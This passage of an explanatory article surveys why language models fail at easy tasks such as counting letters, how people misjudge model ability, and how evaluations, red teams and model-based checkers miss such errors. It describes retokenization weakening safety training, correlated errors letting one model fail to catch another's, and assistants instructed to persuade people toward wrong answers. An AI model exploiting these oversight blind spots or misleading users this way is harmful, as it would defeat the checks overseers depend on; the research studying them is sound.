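The selection also complicates comparisons over time. GPT-5.5 scored 51.7% on family pass^4, but the researchers had picked questions partly because it failed them. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not used in that selection, is a fairer starting point. It scored 54.2%, and its successor GPT-6.2 Sol scored 86.9%. New questions will have to replace the old ones if models keep improving at this rate. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Google has opened a three-week competition with $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail.

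By the time of Claude Fable, models had come close to people on everyday questions in plain text. On SimpleBench, a multiple-choice test of trick questions and common-sense reasoning, that model scored 81.9% and people scored 83.7%. The human score comes from nine people, who answered only some of the 213 questions according to the research group Epoch AI, so the 1.8-point gap is weak evidence that people do better.

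### Which failures could come from the input format?

The researchers did not repeat any questions in another format, for example with spaces between the letters. The exam therefore can't show which errors are representation failures, though that explanation is much more plausible for some skills than for others.

Tokenization could plausibly affect the six families about reversing, reordering or editing strings. It could also affect some of the eight about manipulating symbols by rule and some of the 13 about strict instructions, where the answer depends on particular characters. The case is weaker for the five sorting families, because alphabetical order depends mostly on first letters, which models identify most reliably. The way tokenizers group digits could hurt performance on the three arithmetic families.

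Splitting images into patches and resizing them could contribute to errors in the 51 vision families and in spatial questions with pictures, particularly where objects overlap or a small gap matters. But models often encode visual details that they then fail to use, so not all of these errors would count as representation failures. The input format is an unlikely cause in most of the 18 families on reasoning and language. A model that gives the textbook answer to an altered riddle would probably make the same mistake however the text was split.

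Hidden letters and digits can explain very few of the strongest model's remaining failures. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6.2 Astra gave one wrong answer in 960 tries at mathematical and algorithmic tasks. In nine task families, it failed at least one prompt on five or more of six tries. Five of those families were about vision, two about spatial relations, and two about reasoning and language.

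## Why do people misjudge which tasks a model will find hard?

Someone who can solve a difficult equation can almost certainly add 20 and 183. People judge each other's abilities this way, and it usually works. Mercier (2026) found that people accurately predict how well someone else will do at arithmetic, and describes task difficulty and past accuracy as common cues. Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence* reports that the roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that inferring general ability from one impressive performance works for people but not for machines.

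School tests rely on the same inference. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, describe it with a model in which each person has one level of ability, θ, and each task has one level of difficulty, δ. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty, for example as

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\delta)}}$$

Suppose half of all people are strong (θ = 2) and half are weak (θ = −2), and that an easy task has δ = −2 and a hard one δ = 2. Strong people solve 98% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, while weak people solve 50% and 2%. The table shows how likely a stranger is to be strong, given their result on one task, and what happens when people reason the same way about a model.

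| | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Hard task | 97% likely to be strong. People trust the model with easy tasks, including some that it fails. | 34% likely to be strong. Most people fail too, so opinions change less. |
| Easy task | 66% likely to be strong. Most people succeed too, so opinions change less. | 3% likely to be strong. People dismiss the model, even for hard tasks that it can do. |

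ChatGPT has passed a business-school exam and has also miscounted the r's in "strawberry". Counting letters depends on information that tokens hide and that the exam hardly needs. Someone who saw only one of these results would misjudge the model on the other task by assuming that a single level of ability governs both.

### Do people reason this way about models?

Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people use human difficulty to predict how a model will perform, using 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test. They measured difficulty as the percentage of adults who got a question wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82% of the questions right, compared with 67% for the adults. It failed about a fifth of the questions at every level of difficulty, so human difficulty did not predict its errors. But the 911 people who had to predict its answers expected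 it to get about 90% of the easiest questions right and 65% of the hardest.

As the table suggests, seeing one success raised people's expectations more if the question was hard, and seeing one failure lowered them more if it was easy. Difficulty had a weaker effect after failures. Dreyfuss and Raux estimate that failing a typical easy question lowered expectations by only about five percentage points more than failing a typical hard one.

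Experience did not always correct the mistake. In another experiment, participants assigned 60 tasks to either a human or an AI and learned the result each time. The AI succeeded at 66% of both the easy and the hard tasks, while humans succeeded at 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up giving it both kinds of task, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". These percentages don't show how common the mistake is in workplaces, because each group had fewer than 60 people and the researchers had picked success rates that made overuse of the AI likely.

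People can also make the opposite error and dismiss a useful model, as a field experiment with a parenting chatbot showed. One group of parents saw reasonable mistakes by the chatbot, and another saw less reasonable ones that other parents had rated equally useless. For example, if someone asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is a more reasonable mistake than advice on baby food. After seeing the reasonable mistakes, 49% of participants chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% after the unreasonable ones. Only about 15 people in the first group and about 6 in the second went on to use the chatbot, although most of its answers were very helpful.

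Other studies suggest that people expect models to resemble humans. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted which options GPT-4o would choose in a series of decisions. Their predictions were closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's.

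A newer experiment found no clear evidence that people rely less on an AI tool after it fails at easy tasks than after it fails at hard ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. One, three or five attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. It was 23 cents after errors on the simplest diagrams and 25 cents after errors on the most complex, a difference that could well be due to chance (p = 0.16).

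This conflicts less with the mathematics experiment than it seems to. A rational participant bids up to 50 cents times the expected chance of success, so a five-percentage-point drop in expectations lowers the maximum bid by 2.5 cents. Anthis and colleagues designed their study to detect differences of about 5 cents.

They also suggest that people may not mind strange errors if they can see the pattern. In their experiment, the diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty, which made it easy to notice where the tool failed. People rely on calculators without hesitation, even though calculators are far better than any person at arithmetic and can't do anything else. Language models' errors may be a problem mainly because users can't tell where to expect them, and less because they are unlike human errors.

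### The human generalization function

A single scale of ability is too simple to describe a model with many uses. People expect someone who knows college physics to know elementary mathematics, but they draw no conclusion about whether that person knows Japanese literature. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured such inferences without assuming a single scale.

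Let *b*(*x* | *f*) be a person's belief, from 0 to 1, that model *f* will answer question *x* correctly. The person then sees how the model answers a different question, *x*′, and forms a new belief, *b*(*x* | *x*′, *f*). The human generalization function is the rule that produces this new belief. The change in belief is

$$\Delta(x \mid x', f) = b(x \mid x', f) - b(x \mid f)$$

Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 such judgements in an online survey that didn't name any model. The questions came from 79 tasks, ranging from law and chemistry to logic puzzles, in two standard test collections, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. For most random pairs of questions, the answer to one didn't change people's beliefs about the other. The researchers therefore ran the survey in stages and, after each stage, trained a small language model called BERT to find pairs more likely to change beliefs.

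They then tested whether the changes were predictable, using 492 new pairs, each judged by at least eight people. Given one pair that changed most people's beliefs and one that didn't, BERT correctly identified which was which 81% of the time. A method that used only whether the model had answered *x*′ correctly was right 60% of the time, and GPT-4, given ten examples, was right 64% of the time. People therefore generalize in a consistent way that depends on what the questions are about.

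BERT also predicted that people would be more likely to change their beliefs after a wrong answer than after a right one, with a 46% chance versus 32% across random pairs. In one example, a right answer to a basic question about colour hardly affects expectations for a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer lowers them. This matches the easy-task row of the table above.

### Can a better model do worse in use?

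People choose which questions to give a model, so its performance in use depends on those choices as well as on its ability. Vafa and colleagues write this as

$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\,t(x, f(x))$$

where *h* is the share of the user's questions that are question *x*, and *t* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. A better model gets more questions right, but it can also lead users to ask more questions that it will get wrong.

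Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which people learn first. A user who correctly sees A's limits gives it only arithmetic, and all its answers are right. The same user concludes that B is good at all mathematics and gives it equal amounts of all three subjects, so only 67% of its answers are right. B is more useful in one sense, since it can do two subjects instead of one, but the user can't rely on any particular answer as much.

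Real models also fail at tasks people expect them to manage. People who saw Llama-2 70B solve an economics problem about saving and spending became more confident that it could work out a string of small sums, but it got them wrong. It also answered a question about which player was in which position in a football team, then failed one with almost the same wording.

To compare eight models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's beliefs matched each model's answers. The score gives wrong answers a weight of α, which reflects how costly mistakes are:

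$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\,t\,b + \alpha(1-t)(1-b)\,]}{\mathbb{E}[\,t + \alpha(1-t)\,]}$$

Each α corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when confidence is above α/(1+α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99. The table shows five of the models. Higher scores are better.

| Confidence the user requires | Alpaca 7B | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B | GPT-3.5 turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
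| 50% | 0.466 | 0.494 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.396 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.390 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.388 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 has the best score of all eight models at 50% and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence and so perform worse when mistakes are serious.

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. When α is 99, wrong answers dominate both the numerator and the denominator, so the score is close to people's average doubt about the questions the model gets wrong. GPT-4's 0.379 means people gave it roughly a 62% chance of answering those questions correctly, compared with 61% for Alpaca. With only 500 sampled pairs of questions, some of that difference may be chance. The score also doesn't reflect how many questions each model gets wrong, because the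 denominator cancels that out.

How the researchers calculated beliefs also favours this result. They used BERT's predictions of people's beliefs, which take into account only whether the evaluated model answered *x*′ correctly. A model that answers more questions correctly will therefore raise people's predicted confidence more often, including on questions it then gets wrong. The table suggests that people are slightly more overconfident about the errors of better models, but it doesn't show that they would get more wrong answers from GPT-4 than from Alpaca.

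In a smaller test covering two subjects, Vafa and colleagues found that people's beliefs matched other people's performance better than they matched models' performance. The human answers came from only 15 people. All the models in the study date from 2023 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated the full survey with models from 2025 or 2026. However, newer research shows how closely the errors of more recent models follow how difficult tasks are for people.

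### Do models' errors follow human difficulty?

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) studied 32 models released up to 2023. The tasks were sums, anagrams, geography, science questions and text editing, each rated for difficulty from 0 to 100 based on how many people were expected to fail. All the models did worse as difficulty rose, so human difficulty helped predict errors. But the models also failed at very easy tasks, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly at medium and high difficulty. A user who has watched a model add 50-digit numbers will trust it with 3913 + 92, one of the paper's examples, and may get a wrong answer.

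One likely reason Dreyfuss and Raux found no relationship is that their school questions were all fairly short. The larger study included sums with up to 100 digits and anagrams with up to 20 letters, and longer problems take more steps for both people and models.

Tuck and Verma compared the Spelling Bee results of 2025 models with the success rates of 10,000 human players per puzzle. Human and model difficulty were modestly correlated, with rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.42 for Qwen3, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini. Between 83% and 91% of players found "data", "loll" and "acai", while 94% to 98% of the model configurations missed them. The human figures may be a little high because players could use hints. No model included a word with a forbidden letter in its final answer, so the models seem to have been better at checking words than at producing them.

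In November 2026, *The Shared Word* reported similarly mixed results for Dutch word puzzles. Most models did better on puzzles that more people had solved. Aya Expanse 32B, for example, solved 18% of the puzzles where all three human judgements were wrong and 47% of those where all three were right. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles where all three were wrong, and the researchers found no single reason for this.

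Reasoning may further weaken the relationship between what people find hard and what models find hard. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on GPT-OSS-20B's activations to predict, before the model started writing, how often it would solve school mathematics competition problems. The correlation between the probe's predictions and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 at low reasoning effort to about 0.45 at high effort. The probe also became less accurate at high effort, so noise may explain some of the drop. Another probe, using the same activations, predicted how hard people find a problem much better than the first predicted how often the model would succeed.

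How closely the difficulty of a task for people matches its difficulty for models depends on the task. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) ranked seven types of difficult sentence and found that larger models generally had rankings closer to the human one. But *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) found that when models grade pupils' short answers, disagreement between human graders doesn't predict where the models will go wrong. It suggests that human graders disagree because an answer or a marking scheme is ambiguous, while models often struggle with children's spelling and the way it is split into tokens. On Humanity's First Exam, Google's test of easy questions that some model had failed, the correlation across skills was negative, at −0.64.

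How hard a task is for people seems to be a reasonable guide to how hard it will be for a model when tasks differ in how many steps they take, but it is a poor guide when they differ in how much they depend on letters or visual details, which people perceive without effort.

### Does a failure show that the ability is missing?

Since the 1960s, linguists have distinguished competence, what someone knows, from performance, what the person does on a particular occasion. People who say "I swimmed yesterday", for example, usually know the right form. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should apply the same distinction to machines, which have different limits from people and receive their input in a different form.

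Removing an obstacle shows whether a failure came from the obstacle or from a lack of competence. Babies drop their toys, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which objects float, which suggests that they know about gravity and simply have poor control of their hands. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead. Nim learned some words but not the grammar, so pronunciation wasn't the only problem. Researchers can test for a representation failure in the same way, by changing the input's format and checking whether the model's error goes away.

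Firestone also recommends giving people the constraints that machines face. *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* is a recent example. People answered questions about tricky sentences reasonably well when they could look back at the text. When the researchers made rereading harder, people did worse than a range of models, and GPT-5 made no errors.

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two biases in how people judge a model's competence, defined as its capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. This definition avoids the question of whether a model "knows" anything. The first bias is to assume that a failure always shows a lack of competence, when the cause may be an unrelated demand of the task, too little computation or interference from another process in the network. The second, which Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic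 chauvinism, is to deny that a model is competent because it solves a problem differently from people.

A step in a task that is trivial for people may be a serious obstacle for a model. For example, models could complete letter patterns such as ABC → ABE in the normal alphabet but did worse with a scrambled one. Critics concluded that the models couldn't reason by analogy in general. Defenders replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a tool. Millière and Rathkopf point out that people have to keep track of positions too, but can look back at the scrambled alphabet as they go.

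People also tend to compare models with an idealised human. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this bias "anthropofabulation". A critic who takes one miscounted letter as proof that a model can't count would rarely conclude the same about a person. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) says critics can be consistent by either excusing some mistakes in models as well or counting them against people too.

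One argument for judging models against human thinking is that humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language, and models learn from human writing. Millière and Rathkopf accept human thinking as a starting point but not as a requirement. There is also a risk of explaining away every failure, which would make it impossible to show that a model lacks an ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists tokenization among the things that can hide a model's competence, but also warns against reading human qualities into its output too easily.

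### What the strawberry error shows

GPT-4o's answer of "two" didn't show that it couldn't count to three. Some models of the time answered correctly after listing the letters, which provided both the spelling and more computation. This supports the view that much of the problem was performance rather than ability. But tokenization can't explain why another model spelled the word correctly and still counted two R's, or why several models miscounted lists in which every item was visible.

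Under Millière and Rathkopf's criterion, recovering the letters is part of the task, rather than an obstacle to it, if failures come from the same parts of the system that explain its successes. A model that correctly works out how many r's are in a word must have recovered something about the spelling from its tokens, so failing to recover it is evidence against the model's ability to count letters in words, but not against its ability to count. It is therefore too simple to say either that the model can't count or that it can count but can't see the letters.

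Mechanistic chauvinism, which means denying that a model is competent because it works differently from a person, can affect how people judge a model's correct answers. A model that adds up the number of r's it has learned for each token, as Boman's proof allows, is competent even though no person counts that way, but a model that has memorised the answer to a famous question is not. Asking about many words that rarely appear in such questions would help to distinguish the two.

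If a model masks the wrong digits of a card number, the harm to the user is the same whether the model lacked the ability or the format got in the way. Judged by whether the user gets the right answer, GPT-4o failed the strawberry question and o1-preview passed it. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that, for work in general, a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if people can't tell where it is reliable.

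But the cause matters even to this user, because it affects what to trust the model with next. If hidden letters caused the error, the model may also get letter positions wrong, and the user could ask it to write out the spelling first. If the model was bad at counting, it may also miscount lists of whole words, where spelling doesn't matter. People find all these tasks easy, so the user can't judge which ones to trust the model with by how hard they are for people.

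## What goes wrong when evaluators, red teams and overseers rely on that judgement?

Misjudging what is hard for a model does more harm when the person doing so tests or supervises models, because other people rely on the result. Evaluators measure what a model can do, red teams attack it to find its faults, and overseers check its work once it is in use. None of them can check everything, so they have to guess where the errors will be.

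### Low scores that come from the format

Many people read low scores on ARC's coloured-grid puzzles as a sign that models can't reason abstractly. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested another explanation, that models misread the pictures. They first had a model describe each picture in words, one at a time, so that it couldn't compare pictures and start working out the rule. They then had it solve the puzzle using both the descriptions and the pictures.

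Working from descriptions of the images raised GPT-4o's success rate on Mini-ARC, a set of smaller puzzles, from 8% to 20%. On ACRE, a test about which objects make a board light up, the weaker model LLaVA-1.5 scored 22% without descriptions, 34.5% with its own and 82.5% with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o alone scored 93%. An evaluator who saw only the 22% would have concluded that LLaVA-1.5 couldn't do the reasoning, when it mostly could.

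The researchers also read the models' reasoning and attributed about 80% of failures to misperception. That share is probably too high, because they classified each failure by its earliest mistake. A misread puzzle counted as a perception error even if the model would have missed the rule anyway. In a sample of 50 Mini-ARC puzzles, the descriptions cut perception errors from 39 to 24, but reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13, offsetting about half of the improvement. The original score understated GPT-4o's reasoning ability, which was still weak.

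Models sometimes do better with pictures than with text. ARC-AGI-3 is a newer test in which the player has to discover a game's rules by playing it. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro received the board for the first level of one game as 4,096 numbers, and it failed after 200 to 300 actions. When it received the same board as a picture, it needed 12 to 24 actions, compared with about 10 for people. Banwait ran a single trial, so the figures are rough, but the gap is large. On the much smaller grids that Wen and colleagues used, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro located shapes better in text than in pictures. An evaluator therefore can't tell in advance which format will be fair to the model.

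### Scores that change with a single character

A single space at the end of a prompt can change a ranking. In many multiple-choice tests, the prompt ends with "Answer:" and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the tokens for A, B, C and D. Llama 3.1 has two tokens for D, number 35 without a space in front and number 423 with one. The evaluator can get the same text, "Answer: D", by ending the prompt with a space and looking up token 35, or by leaving the space out and looking up token 423.

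*Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two conventions on 15 open models. On MMLU, a widely used test of school and university subjects, keeping the space with the letter raised every model's score by 0.1 to 2.5 points. It also changed which model led: Qwen 2.5 72B beat Llama 3.1 70B by 83.2% to 82.6% with the space kept with the letter, but lost by 81.9% to 82.3% under the other convention. The largest gain, on a different test, was over 11 points. These gains fit the general problem with prompts that end in a stray space. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote out its reasoning before answering, the difference between the conventions shrank to half a point.

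Prompts often include a few worked examples, and the evaluator has to choose a separator to put between them. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 separators, such as commas and hash signs. The gap between the best and worst separator on MMLU was 18 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 24 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29 for Gemma 2 9B. By changing the separator, they could rank any of these models first. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with a question mark.

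Ranges like these exaggerate the everyday problem because they compare extremes. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so the question mark alone accounts for over half of the variance. *The Wording Effect* (2026) reports that accuracy varied by 74.7 points on average between valid wordings of the same problems, across eight models and three benchmarks. The same caution applies to that figure, because the range widens as an evaluator tries more wordings. Models also lost right answers to rewording more often than they gained them. This may be because the original wording was in their training data, but a model that gets most questions right also has more right answers to lose.

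Most of these effects are not representation failures. A question mark between two examples, for instance, hides nothing the model needs. But a score from one format still reflects both what the model can do and how it reacts to that format. Averaging over formats hides how much performance differs between them. For example, Gemini 4 Carbon's overall score on Humanity's First Exam doesn't show that the model did much worse on vision than on mathematical and algorithmic tasks.

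### When a famous example stops being a test

The strawberry question now reveals little about a model's ability to count letters. In *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) present screenshots from January 2026 as evidence that developers had trained recent models on the question itself. Screenshots of a model's answers can't establish what was in its training data, but a model could have picked up the answer from the many web pages that discuss the question, even if its developers never deliberately trained it on the question.

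The leading models of November 2025 answered the original "strawberry" question correctly but still failed on close variants. Rabe and colleagues show errors by ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini. Gemini miscounted when the researchers misspelled "strawberry" with an extra r and added a distracting remark in brackets, and a made-up word also caused an error. The researchers picked these examples from a few attempts to trip the models up, so the examples don't show how often such errors happened. The best models of late 2026 make very few errors of this kind when they reason before answering.

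When models failed the famous letter-counting question in 2024, people concluded that they couldn't count. An evaluator who relied on the same question in 2025 would have concluded that models had learned to count letters. Random strings, such as those in SyntaxBench, avoid this problem because no web page gives the answers.

### What red teams overlook

Red teams look for prompts that make a model break its rules or behave strangely. Much of a tester's intuition comes from dealing with people, who give in to pressure, flattery or a plausible false story. Models share some of these weaknesses because they learn from human writing, so tests based on this intuition are useful, but the tests are unlikely to reveal faults that no person has.

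Glitch tokens, which some models fail to repeat when asked, are the clearest example. Anyone who can read can repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", so nobody would think to test a colleague on it. Rumbelow and Watkins found the fault by studying embeddings, not by trying to trick ChatGPT in conversation.

Similar gaps can affect safety. According to *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, 2026), safety training on text split into tokens in the standard way may not fully carry over to the same text split differently.

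It is less clear how much ordinary formatting changes affect the results of safety tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such tests, cites a case in which formatting changed Llama 2 13B's accuracy on ordinary tasks by up to 76 points, but treats a similar effect on safety scores as untested. Rerunning a test with the same prompt template shows only whether the result repeats. The survey recommends that safety studies publish their templates and try reasonable changes to them.

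### Checking what looks hard

A reviewer who can't check everything can reasonably start with whatever looks hard, but this catches more errors than a random check only if errors are concentrated there. In Dreyfuss and Raux's study, ChatGPT failed easy and hard questions about equally often, so checking the harder half of its answers would have caught about half of the errors, the same as checking a random half. On Humanity's First Exam, models did worst at some of the skills that people find easiest, so starting with the hard-looking tasks could catch even fewer errors than a random check. Research on the human generalization function suggests that right answers on the hard tasks can also make the reviewer more confident in the rest.

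In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (November 2026) reported four experiments on what happens when people don't check at all. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

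The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, a helpful assistant always argued for the right answer and an unhelpful one for the wrong answer. In the fifth, the assistant always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often participants adopted the assistant's answer in that last conversation. "Feedback" means they learned the right answer after each conversation.

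| Experiment | Participant's own answer to the last question | Feedback | Helpful assistant so far | Unhelpful assistant so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsure | yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | Unsure | no | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | Confident and right | yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | Confident and right | no | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, a record of four wrong answers didn't reduce people's trust. The difference between 38% and 48% could well be due to chance. Participants did resist some of the false claims. In the early conversations of Experiment 2, when the assistant disagreed with them, they adopted 53% of the unhelpful assistant's answers, compared with 83% of the helpful one's. But this resistance didn't make them more sceptical of the unhelpful assistant later.

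The 67% figure is the most relevant to representation failures. These participants had seen the assistant get four answers right. It then argued against a correct answer they had typically been about 95% sure of, and two-thirds of them gave in. A model that handles difficult work well and then gets something simple wrong puts its user in a similar position. Feedback raised the helpful assistant's success at persuading participants from 38% to 67%, which fits poorly with Jones and colleagues' conclusion that trust in AI starts high and is lost rather than gained.

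Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers given the same instructions. Participants ended up with the adviser's answer 83% of the time when the adviser was GPT-5 and 65% of the time when the adviser was human.

These figures probably overstate how often people would accept an ordinary miscount. The assistants had instructions to persuade, whereas a model that miscounts letters usually just gives the wrong number. In Experiment 3, 17% of participants who saw only a one-line hint with no argument adopted the wrong answer, compared with 42% after a conversation. Participants earned nothing extra for being right, and those in the first three experiments were all students at one American university.

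The questions were also hard for people, so participants couldn't easily check the answers. People find letter counts easy, though, and the researchers used the strawberry question to check whether participants were paying attention. An overseer can get feedback on such a task by looking at the word, but has little reason to look when the task seems trivial.

### When the checker is also a model

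Companies increasingly use one model to check another, because people are slow and expensive. This helps only if the checker doesn't make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate of false agreement is

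$$\text{FA} = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 4% of the time. That rate rises to 8.2% if their errors have a correlation of 0.26, and to 9.8% if the correlation is 0.36.

Those are the average correlations that Gorbett and colleagues found for pairs from the same model family and from different families, using probes on the activations of 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. Choosing a checker from another family therefore helps only a little. False agreement was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them with one type of probe, and 8.4% and 8.9% with another. By the formula, halving both error rates in the example would help much more, reducing false agreement from 9.8% to 4.2%. When the models gave their verdicts as text, both models in a pair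 accepted 13.3% of false claims.

Evaluators can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answer. A model that accepts both "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" must be wrong about one of them. But this check misses consistent mistakes. A model will pass if it accepts that "strawberry" has two r's and rejects every other number.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges overrate models weaker than themselves because they accept wrong answers that match their own. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a cheaper, faster kind of AI judge made many of the same errors, even when they came from different companies.

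For pictures, there is direct evidence that checkers make mistakes because they misperceive the input. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) cites research showing that most errors by image judges are errors of perception, and that the best judge on one benchmark is right 75% to 80% of the time, compared with over 90% for people. According to *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a judge that misreads a picture tends to reward answers that contain visual mistakes. In HumanSightBench, four models all read "cirto" as "grito", so none of them could have corrected another.

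There is less evidence on letters, and the results vary by task. In Uzan and Pinter's tests, models' errors overlapped less on counting letters than on finding a letter's last position, which suggests that a second model might well catch a miscount but would help less with last position.

### How to diagnose a representation failure

An evaluator can find out whether the input format caused an error by changing one thing at a time. Suppose a model answers "two" when asked how many r's are in "forerunner", which has three.

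The evaluator first needs new test words, perhaps 200, that don't appear in well-known examples. "Forerunner" has ten letters and three r's, like "strawberry", and so does the invented word "glarrupery". The set should include real words as well as invented ones, because tokenizers tend to split invented words into more pieces, which makes their letters easier to identify.

The next step is to ask every question again with the same content in another format, in this case with spaces between the letters. Say the model gets 60 words wrong in normal spelling and 24 wrong with spaces, including 18 that it gets wrong both ways. Then 42 words are wrong only in normal spelling and 6 are wrong only with spaces. McNemar's test, which *Mind the Gap* used to compare its two conventions, looks only at the words whose result changed:

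$$\chi^2 = \frac{(42-6)^2}{42+6} = 27$$

A value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if the two formats were equally hard, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Adding the spaces eliminated 36 of the 60 errors, or 60%.

Spaces also make the input longer, which gives the model more computation before it answers. A control version should therefore leave the word intact and add the same number of tokens elsewhere, such as filler symbols after the question. The evaluator should also compare words that have the same number of letters but different numbers of tokens, so that word length doesn't distort the result.

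Each question needs several runs at the same reasoning setting. If a model gets a word right 70% of the time, it will fail on one try and succeed on the next in 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of cases, even if changing the format makes no difference. Repeated runs also show how reliable the model is, which is why Humanity's First Exam uses them.

Finally, the evaluator should run the questions with and without a tool such as Python. A program receives the actual characters instead of tokens, so if the evaluator leaves the tool on by accident, a right answer shows little about what the model can do alone.

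| Comparison | Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Famous example and fresh words | Only the famous example is right | The model has learned that answer |
| Normal spelling and spaced letters | Most errors disappear with spaces | Tokens hid the letters, if the control version doesn't help as much |
| | Errors remain | The model miscounts or misunderstands the question |
| Normal spelling and added filler | Errors disappear with filler | The extra computation or the changed prompt helped |
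| Equal length, different numbers of tokens | More errors when the tokens are fewer and longer | Tokens hid the letters |
| | No difference | The number of tokens matters little for this task |
| Repeated runs | Always wrong | The model fails consistently on this input |
| | Sometimes right | The model can do the task but is unreliable |
| With and without a tool | Right only with the tool | The model understands the question but can't reliably find or count the letters itself |
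| | Wrong both ways | The model misunderstood the question, copied the word wrongly or misused the result |

A success with the tool doesn't show whether the model had trouble identifying the letters or counting them, because the program does both.

The procedure also works for pictures, using a written description as the other format, as in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. Someone who hasn't seen the question should check the description, since it could give away part of the answer. Another option is to change the type of question. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) compares matched multiple-choice, true/false, fill-in and open versions of the same question. The raw scores aren't directly comparable, because guessing succeeds half the time on a true/false question and hardly ever on an open one.

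In the example, 24 errors remain after the letters are separated. To find out why, the evaluator can ask the model to count how often a whole word appears in a list, which requires no spelling. If the model also gets those counts wrong, at least some of the remaining errors probably come from counting.

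## Do models recognise these weak spots and work around them?

People usually multiply numbers like 324 and 87332 on paper. To do this, they have to know a written method, realise that mental arithmetic will probably fail, and then use the written method. A model that is bad at counting letters likewise needs a workaround, a way of detecting when its direct answer is unreliable, and a tendency to use the workaround in those cases. It can have one of these without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

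### Writing the letters out

If GPT-4o writes "s t r a w b e r r y" before it counts the r's, its input then contains the word as ten tokens, one for each letter, as well as the original single token. Each letter after the first shares a token with the space before it, so all three r's are the same token. The model can then count that token instead of working out which letters the original token contains.

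The spelling itself has to come from memory. This is usually the easier part, as the spelling tests by Hiraoka and Inui showed. The counting becomes easier too if the model writes a running total after each letter:

s 0, t 0, r 1, a 1, w 1, b 1, e 1, r 2, r 3, y 3

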